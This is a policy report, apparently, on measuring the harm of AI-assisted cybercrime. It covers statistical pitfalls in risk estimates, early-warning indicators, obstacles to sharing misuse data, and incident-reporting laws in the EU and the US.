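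This method can understate the risk. Suppose a quarter of the hackers in a class are able to launch a worm. If only one hacker is willing, the chance that this hacker is able is 25%. If ten are willing, the chance that at least one is able is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. The model treats both cases alike, and the report acknowledges that a separate figure for the number of attackers might have been better. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that AI does not help defenders, which overstates the risk.

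The estimate of willingness is probably the weakest input. GovAI's researchers estimated a 4% yearly probability that at least one team of about ten experienced hackers would be willing. The median estimate was 60% among the experts they surveyed and 90% among superforecasters. Only four experts answered that part of the survey.

The report also makes a mistake in a calculation with zero events. It assumes that North Korea could have launched major worms between 1998 and 2009, notes that it launched none, and infers an upper limit of 8% a year, or about one in 12. But at 8% a year, 12 years without an attack would occur 37% of the time, so they are little evidence against a higher rate. The rule of three gives a limit of 3 ÷ 12, or 0.25 attacks a year, which is a yearly probability of about 22%. The superforecasters' median for states of North Korea's level, 18%, is within that limit, but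 the experts' 57% is well above it. The years without an attack can't by themselves justify the report's own range of 2% to 5%.

Part of the survey, which ran from July 2025 to January 2026, is already out of date. The median expert expected AI to provide this level of help with elite exploits in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the report now calls both forecasts conservative. It does not rule out that an unrestricted model as capable as Mythos Preview would already provide this level of help.

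### How long a change takes to show

Cybercrime has plenty of precedents, but a change in its rate still takes time to detect. Suppose a country records 20 serious attacks a month, and a new model raises the true rate by 20%. An analyst compares periods of equal length before and after the model's release. For the expected rise to reach two standard errors, the earlier period has to contain about 220 attacks, which means 11 months of records both before and after the release. By then, developers will have released newer models. Detecting a doubling would require only about 12 attacks in the earlier period, or less than three weeks of records.

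Publication takes longer still. The newest breaches in Verizon's 2026 report date from October 2025, before the release of Mythos Preview or Astra. Anyone who uses the report to estimate current risk assumes that neither these models nor anything else has changed the rates since.

### Signals from autumn 2026

That assumption now looks doubtful. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

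This is unusually direct evidence about AI, because the centre described how attackers were using it. It suggests that attempts have increased more in number than in skill. But "marked" could mean 30% or 300%, and the statement doesn't establish how many attacks succeeded or how much damage they did. An agency will also find more AI use once it starts looking for it.

By contrast, the Japanese figures give a precise count but much weaker evidence about AI. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about 52 a day, compared with fewer than 7, so the rate rose nearly eightfold or more. If the breaches were independent, chance can't explain a rise that large.

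AI may not have caused the increase in reports. If one break-in at a software supplier led 600 of its customers to file reports, the remaining 230 would be only about twice the spring rate. Some reports may also concern breaches that happened months earlier. A comparison with October 2025 would be fairer than one with the spring. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but this has not been confirmed. AI would account for about 87% of the October reports if it caused the whole increase, but its share could be close to zero if the cause was a break-in at a single supplier or a change in reporting.

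The two signals are more convincing together because a change in how Japanese companies report breaches would not affect what British investigators see. VulnCheck also counted more than twice as many newly exploited flaws per day after June as before. All three signals could still reflect greater vigilance after a year of news about AI hacking.

The British evidence is mainly about attempts, so a sensible first step would be to raise the estimated number of attempts per attacker, widen its range, and leave the cost per successful attack unchanged until insurers have settled some of the autumn's claims. An analyst shouldn't multiply last year's losses by eight. Verizon's percentages for what happens after a break-in, such as the share of victims who pay a ransom, may still be usable.

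### Leading indicators

A leading indicator changes before the harm does, or at least before the harm appears in records. Lukosiute and colleagues suggest several for cybercrime, such as signs of AI-written code in malware, discussion of AI tools on criminal forums, and changes in how fraud gangs operate. For example, if a language model can keep up conversations with victims, the boss of a scam compound needs fewer workers or can assign each one more victims. Either change might become visible before the victims realise they have lost anything.

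Each indicator can mislead:

| Indicator | What it could reveal early | Why it might mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written code in malware | Attackers building tools faster | Ordinary programmers use AI too, and the code may work no better |
| Talk on criminal forums | Interest in a new model or method | Sellers exaggerate, and serious criminals may talk in private |
| Staffing of scam compounds | AI replacing workers or raising their output | Police raids also reduce staff |
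| More sophisticated attacks in security logs | Less skilled attackers gaining ability | Better detection can make attacks look more sophisticated |
| Tests of AI on typical attacks | What attackers could soon do | Attackers may not use the capability |

The price of exploits could be another early sign. The worm report estimates that an elite exploit costs between $100,000 and $10 million to develop, and governments pay millions for one. If AI made exploits easy to build, their price should fall, probably before most victims noticed anything. A fall could also mean that buyers had started building their own.

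### A standing panel

Lukosiute and colleagues propose combining such signals in three steps. Researchers first choose a set of attacks that represents the main kinds of cybercrime, and weight each kind by its share of total damage. They then decide which measurable signals would show AI's effect on each kind. Finally, a standing panel of security practitioners, researchers and economists meets periodically to judge whether AI's cumulative effect has crossed a threshold, such as a 20% increase in damage from one kind of crime.

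Suppose investment fraud causes 40% of the damage, invoice fraud 20%, ransomware 10% and everything else 30%. If the panel judges that AI has raised these by 15%, 30%, 10% and 5%, the overall increase is:

(0.4 × 15%) + (0.2 × 30%) + (0.1 × 10%) + (0.3 × 5%) = 14.5%

That is about $73 billion a year on the $500 billion baseline. Invoice fraud has crossed the 20% threshold, but cybercrime as a whole has not.

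The panel still has to use judgment to turn signals into percentages. If AI-written code turns up in twice as many malware samples, that could mean damage rose by 2% or by 20%. But a permanent panel can get the feedback that experts on AI misuse usually lack, because its members can write down how they expect each signal to change, check those predictions, and answer the same questions again six months later.

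A fixed set of attacks also misses new kinds of crime, because any kind that doesn't exist yet has a weight of zero. The panel would need to review the set regularly and estimate unprecedented harms separately, much as the two GovAI reports do.

An estimate should also consider who the victims are. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that large companies and rich countries account for most security spending, so they may benefit most from AI defences. If attacks on big banks fell by 10% while attacks on small clinics doubled, an average across all victims might not show the serious harm to the clinics.

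### Capability tests and incident data

People who favour capability tests argue that incident data arrive too late, as they would have for Astra. Someone must be harmed before the first incident can be reported, and a worm or an epidemic may harm millions.

The case for incident data is that a capability does no harm until somebody uses it, and people often don't. In 2008, a criminal group built a worm called Conficker that took over about 10 million computers. According to a report on the worm, fear of prosecution kept the group from ever using this network for a major attack. A forecast based only on the group's abilities would have greatly overestimated the harm.

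Defenders also respond to attacks, and tests of a model cannot measure how well they will do so. After the worms of the early 2000s, Microsoft began to issue patches on a regular schedule and made automatic updates the default in Windows XP, which raised the share of up-to-date users from 5% to 90%. Major worms then became rare. A forecast from 2003 that considered only attackers' skills would have been badly wrong by 2010. However, Microsoft made these changes in response to attacks, after the early worms had already harmed users.

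How much weight each kind of evidence deserves depends on how often the harm happens and whether people can recover from it. For phishing or ransomware, a developer can set safeguards based on tests and revise them within months as incidents accumulate. If attacks stay level while a capable model is widely available without restrictions, the developer has good reason to lower its estimate. For an engineered epidemic, a few years without one would be expected even if the risk had risen sevenfold, as it does in Righetti's scenario. The estimate then has to rely mainly on tests and trials, and a developer should not relax its safeguards just because no such epidemic has occurred.

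## Obtaining data that companies and governments do not share

Analysts now have to guess many numbers that could be calculated from existing records. Each organisation has only part of the record of a crime, and most keep their part private.

### Who holds what

Suppose a criminal has a chatbot write an email impersonating a builder's supplier, and the builder pays a false £40,000 invoice. The AI provider has the prompt and the account details, and only it can be sure that AI wrote the email, but it doesn't know whether anybody paid. The builder has the email and knows how much was lost. The bank knows which account received the money, the insurer knows what it paid out, and the police have a complaint if the builder made one. A security firm may have a copy of the email, but only if one of its customers received it.

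To connect these files, someone has to find a detail that appears in two of them, such as the recipient's address or the bank account on the invoice. Sometimes there isn't one, because the criminal asked for a template and filled in the names later. Even when there is, neither the provider nor the insurer can search both the prompts and the claims.

A joined record would need at least six fields:

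| Field | Why an analyst needs it | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the crime | To match records and compare periods | Victim, police, insurer |
| Type of harm | To compare similar crimes | Victim, police, insurer |
| Evidence of AI use | To separate proof from suspicion | AI provider, sometimes investigators |
| Loss | To estimate severity | Victim, bank, insurer |
| Exposure | To turn a count into a rate | Insurer (policies), AI provider (active accounts) |
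| Detection method | To tell more crime from better detection | Whoever found the case |

Exposure is often the hardest to obtain. As Mengesha and colleagues point out, outsiders rarely know how many people use a particular AI system.

Matching even a small share of AI providers' cases to insurer or police records would help. Suppose criminals commit 10,000 AI-assisted frauds in a year. Half of the frauds involve a provider that shares data, the provider catches a fifth of those, and insurers or police have records of a tenth of the victims. If these chances are independent, about 100 frauds appear in both sets of records. If 20 of those 100 victims mentioned AI in their complaints, then roughly 13% to 29% of all victims of AI-assisted fraud probably do. Analysts need that percentage to correct the FBI's AI label. The 100 cases would over-represent careless criminals, and they would show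 only that AI was involved, not that it changed the outcome.

### Why the data stay private

Companies have good reasons not to share this information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that sharing loses its value quickly if participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. Sharing can also violate customer privacy, compromise open investigations or teach attackers. Each concern rules out some kinds of sharing but allows others.

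A company that admits its model helped a thief, or that its own staff let one in, makes a statement that lawyers can use against it. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies that share data on cyber threats some protection from liability. A stopgap measure keeps that protection in place only until 11 December 2026, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Three dozen business groups have pressed Congress to renew the law, Geller (2026) reported in November in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*. Even if Congress renews it, the protection will probably be more useful to a company sharing a malware sample than to one sharing data on its customers' fraud losses.

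Prompts and insurance claims can contain names, health details and business secrets, so privacy law limits who may see them. Totals raise fewer problems, provided no group is so small that readers can identify its members. A provider and an insurer can also find out how many targeted companies appear in both their records. Each uses the same secret key to turn the company names into codes, then gives only the codes to a third party that counts the matches. If the codes were made without a secret key, anyone who had them could encode a list of all known companies and see which ones matched.

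Police and providers also keep quiet about open cases to avoid warning suspects. This justifies delaying disclosure, but not withholding the data permanently. A year's delay would do little harm to an estimate of baseline crime, but it would make the data useless for a decision made as quickly as the one to release Astra.

Competition is a harder obstacle to data sharing. Providers that want to hide their number of active accounts from rivals can publish bans per million accounts, but that rate makes a vigilant company look bad. If criminals make up the same share of two providers' accounts, and one provider catches 60% of them while the other catches 20%, the first will report three times as many bans per million. An independent auditor could correct for this by opening test accounts that imitate criminals. If a provider bans 120 of 200 test accounts, it catches about 60%, and dividing its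 correct bans by 0.6 gives a rough estimate of how many criminal accounts it has. That estimate would be too low if real criminals are more careful than the auditor.

Publishing working exploits or prompts that defeat safeguards could teach attackers, but publishing the number of people who tried them carries little of that risk. Vetted researchers could study the prompts in a secure setting and publish only their findings.

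Published totals avoid most of these objections, but nobody can match them to individual crimes. If a provider bans 500 accounts for invoice fraud and insurers receive 2,000 claims for it, the banned users could be responsible for none of the claims or all of them. Totals may be enough to show whether detected misuse is growing, but someone has to see individual records to work out what it costs.

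### What companies tell investors

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) already have to disclose some of their AI risks, because their filings must describe any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important. Misleading statements can lead to legal liability. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these filings cover the harms in public incident databases.

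They collected 9,001 AI incidents from three databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the AI systems involved. Language models sorted both the incidents and the risk warnings into 24 types of risk, and human coders checked samples of the results. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had made suitable filings both before and after. The researchers then checked whether those filings disclosed the incident's type of risk:

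| When the company disclosed the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

Companies reported the incident themselves in only 33 cases (1.7%). The share of incidents with a match is much higher, at half, because a general warning that AI may produce false information counts as a match for any incident of that type.

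Many of the matches may also be due more to long lists of warnings than to foresight. When Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year, 54% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, still matched an earlier warning by chance, compared with 62% in the real data. The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies now list more kinds of AI risk, but the drop doesn't show that they reveal more about what has happened.

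The sample mixes misuse with accidents and other harms. In the category closest to AI-assisted crime (fraud, scams and manipulation), 42% of incidents had no matching disclosure. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that the victims bear most of these losses. If scammers advertise on Facebook with a deepfake, Meta bears little of the cost, partly because the law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post. Investors therefore have little reason to care about these losses, and companies have little reason to mention them in their filings.

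SEC filings also leave out private companies. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was in the matched sample. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no registered company.

Asking companies directly has not worked much better. In 2023, the AI Incident Database began recording official responses from the developers and deployers involved in incidents, but only 5.8% of new incidents had one, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025).

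The 1.7% and 5.8% figures cover only incidents that had already become public. An analyst could not use either as a reporting rate to scale up a count, because they exclude incidents known only to the companies.

### What the law requires

Governments can demand records that companies won't volunteer. So far, the rules written for AI cover very little misuse, and the broader cybersecurity rules apply whether or not the attacker used AI.

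| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | What becomes public | Misuse it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | No duty to publish | Serious harms that fit the definition |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 | Mainly catastrophes |
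| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Anonymised annual summary from 2028 | Mainly catastrophes |
| US critical-infrastructure rule, not yet in force | Serious cyber incident or ransom payment | 72 hours, or 24 hours for a ransom | Anonymised findings | Attacks with or without AI |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Exploited software flaw or severe security incident | 24-hour warning, then a full notification within 72 hours | Reports go to authorities | Attacks with or without AI |

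The EU AI Act has two reporting duties. One covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and those reports go to national authorities. The other is more relevant to misuse such as scams, which are more likely to involve a general-purpose chatbot. Under it, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The Code of Practice, as published in 2025, sets deadlines for developers that signed it: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

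A developer can only report harm it knows about, and it seldom hears from a criminal's victims. Mengesha and colleagues also object that the definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that most people would consider serious, and that no EU body has to combine or publish the reports. The Act and the Code separately require developers to monitor their systems after release, but neither specifies how to analyse the results. If regulators prescribed a common set of fields for that monitoring, it might produce counts of ordinary misuse as well as disasters.

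The threshold is much higher in California and New York, where misuse counts as a critical safety incident mainly when it causes a catastrophe on the scale that SB 53 defines. Complaints that the FBI labelled as AI-related in 2025 involved $893 million in losses, which would have fallen short of the $1 billion threshold even if a single attack had caused them all.

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident, according to the State Assembly's analysis of the bill. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act allows 72 hours from when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

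The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires the state's reporting form to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. That may be enough for an official to decide whether to investigate. But the required fields don't include the loss, the exposure or how the developer detected the incident, so an analyst could do little with them.

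Outsiders won't see the individual reports in either state. California's statute (as hosted by Counsel Stack) exempts them from the public records law, and New York has a similar exemption. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first annual summary as due on 1 January 2027. That summary may well contain no misuse, even if AI-assisted fraud costs billions of dollars.

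The American rule on critical infrastructure would collect reports of far more attacks. It implements a 2022 law known as CIRCIA and went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. It was still pending on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Once the rule takes effect, covered organisations will have 72 hours to report a qualifying incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. For now, only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA. Others can report voluntarily, and CISA can protect what they submit from public disclosure.

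CISA has also redesigned its reporting form, which now uses terms from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue to describe attackers' behaviour. Anthropic classified its banned accounts with the same catalogue, so analysts could compare what criminals ask a model for with what victims experience. The new questions that Mascellino describes cover malware, social engineering, hacking and insiders, but not AI. Victims often couldn't answer a question about AI, though investigators sometimes could.

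Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. A final report on an exploited flaw is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, and one on a severe incident within a month, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page. Organisations that support open-source software must also report to the extent that they help develop such products, according to the *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA runs the platform that receives the reports, and national response teams share them with one another, though a team can delay sharing in exceptional cases for security reasons.

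These reports could eventually settle some of the disagreement between private lists of exploited flaws, because every manufacturer has the same legal duty, but they won't show whether AI was involved. They could also create a false trend, because manufacturers that now have to look for exploitation may announce more of it. The duty began in the same autumn that VulnCheck's count of exploited flaws jumped, so attributing that jump to AI would first require checking how many of the new entries came from manufacturers' own announcements.

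### Sharing between AI developers

The Frontier Model Forum runs a private information exchange under a voluntary agreement that its member companies signed in March 2025. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI can use it to share information about flaws in models and their safeguards, threats from people trying to break into or manipulate models, and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards), security flaws and safety procedures. The Forum plans to test sharing with other frontier AI companies and to explore sharing with governments.

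This probably helps members prevent misuse, but it is a poor source for estimating harm. A romance scammer who uses a chatbot to write affectionate messages hasn't broken into the model and may not have needed a jailbreak, so the case fits none of the three categories well. The agreement also limits recipients to nine uses of the information, including threat detection, model evaluation and safety research, and none of them refers to estimating losses.

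A modest extension could still improve estimates of how many people are banned. Developers could compare coded details of banned users, such as phone numbers or payment cards, to see how often the same person appears at several companies. If three providers each ban 1,000 people for fraud, the total could be anywhere from 1,000 to 3,000 people, and the comparison would narrow that range. The comparison wouldn't show how much money anyone stole, because all six companies see mainly the attacker's side.

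The Forum argues for keeping voluntary sharing separate from mandatory reporting. Companies would tell rivals less about suspicious patterns if doing so could oblige them to tell a regulator. The Forum also wants narrow definitions of reportable incidents, since broad ones could make serious cases hard to find among trivial reports. Its members have an interest in reporting less, but the concern is reasonable. Amazon's large number of reports on its training data shows the problem that can arise when the threshold is low and the reports lack detail.

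But narrow reporting is much less useful for estimating harm than for responding to emergencies. An official who has to act within hours wants ten serious reports, while an analyst would learn more from a count of 10,000 small frauds, because a change in the rate can be detected sooner when events are frequent. A law could serve both by requiring quick, detailed reports of severe incidents and quarterly totals of the rest. The totals would need little investigation, and officials wouldn't have to read about each minor incident.

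### Pooling records under one format

Verizon's breach report shows that competitors will contribute sensitive records on terms that suit them. Verizon converts cases from almost a hundred organisations to one format and publishes combined results, so contributors don't have to make their clients' files public.

Public AI incident databases have no such common format. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, compared two of them using data from May 2024 and found only six compatible fields: an identifier, a title, a description, the date, and the system's developer and deployer. A joined record of misuse would need six fields, but the date was the only one of those that was compatible between the two databases.

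Verizon's dataset can't measure AI misuse as it stands because it lacks exposure data, leaves out most fraud against individuals, and doesn't connect breaches to the AI accounts used in them. Verizon compared its breaches with Anthropic's banned accounts only by technique.

A pool for AI misuse could keep Verizon's basic arrangement and also ask contributors for their exposure in each period, such as the number of policies or active accounts, and for the evidence of AI use in each case. Contributors would record "investigators found none" separately from "nobody checked". Suppose 50 of the pool's 1,000 cases show evidence of AI use. That is 5% of all cases, but if investigators checked only 200, it is 25% of the cases they checked. Those 200 may not be typical, because investigators are more likely to check when they already suspect AI, so the pool should also have them check a random sample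 of cases.

In return, AI providers could learn which accounts caused the most harm. At present, a provider that bans 1,000 suspected fraudsters seldom learns which of them stole anything. If coded matches with insurers' claims showed that 30 of those accounts accounted for most of the losses, the provider could study what those 30 had in common and look for similar accounts first.
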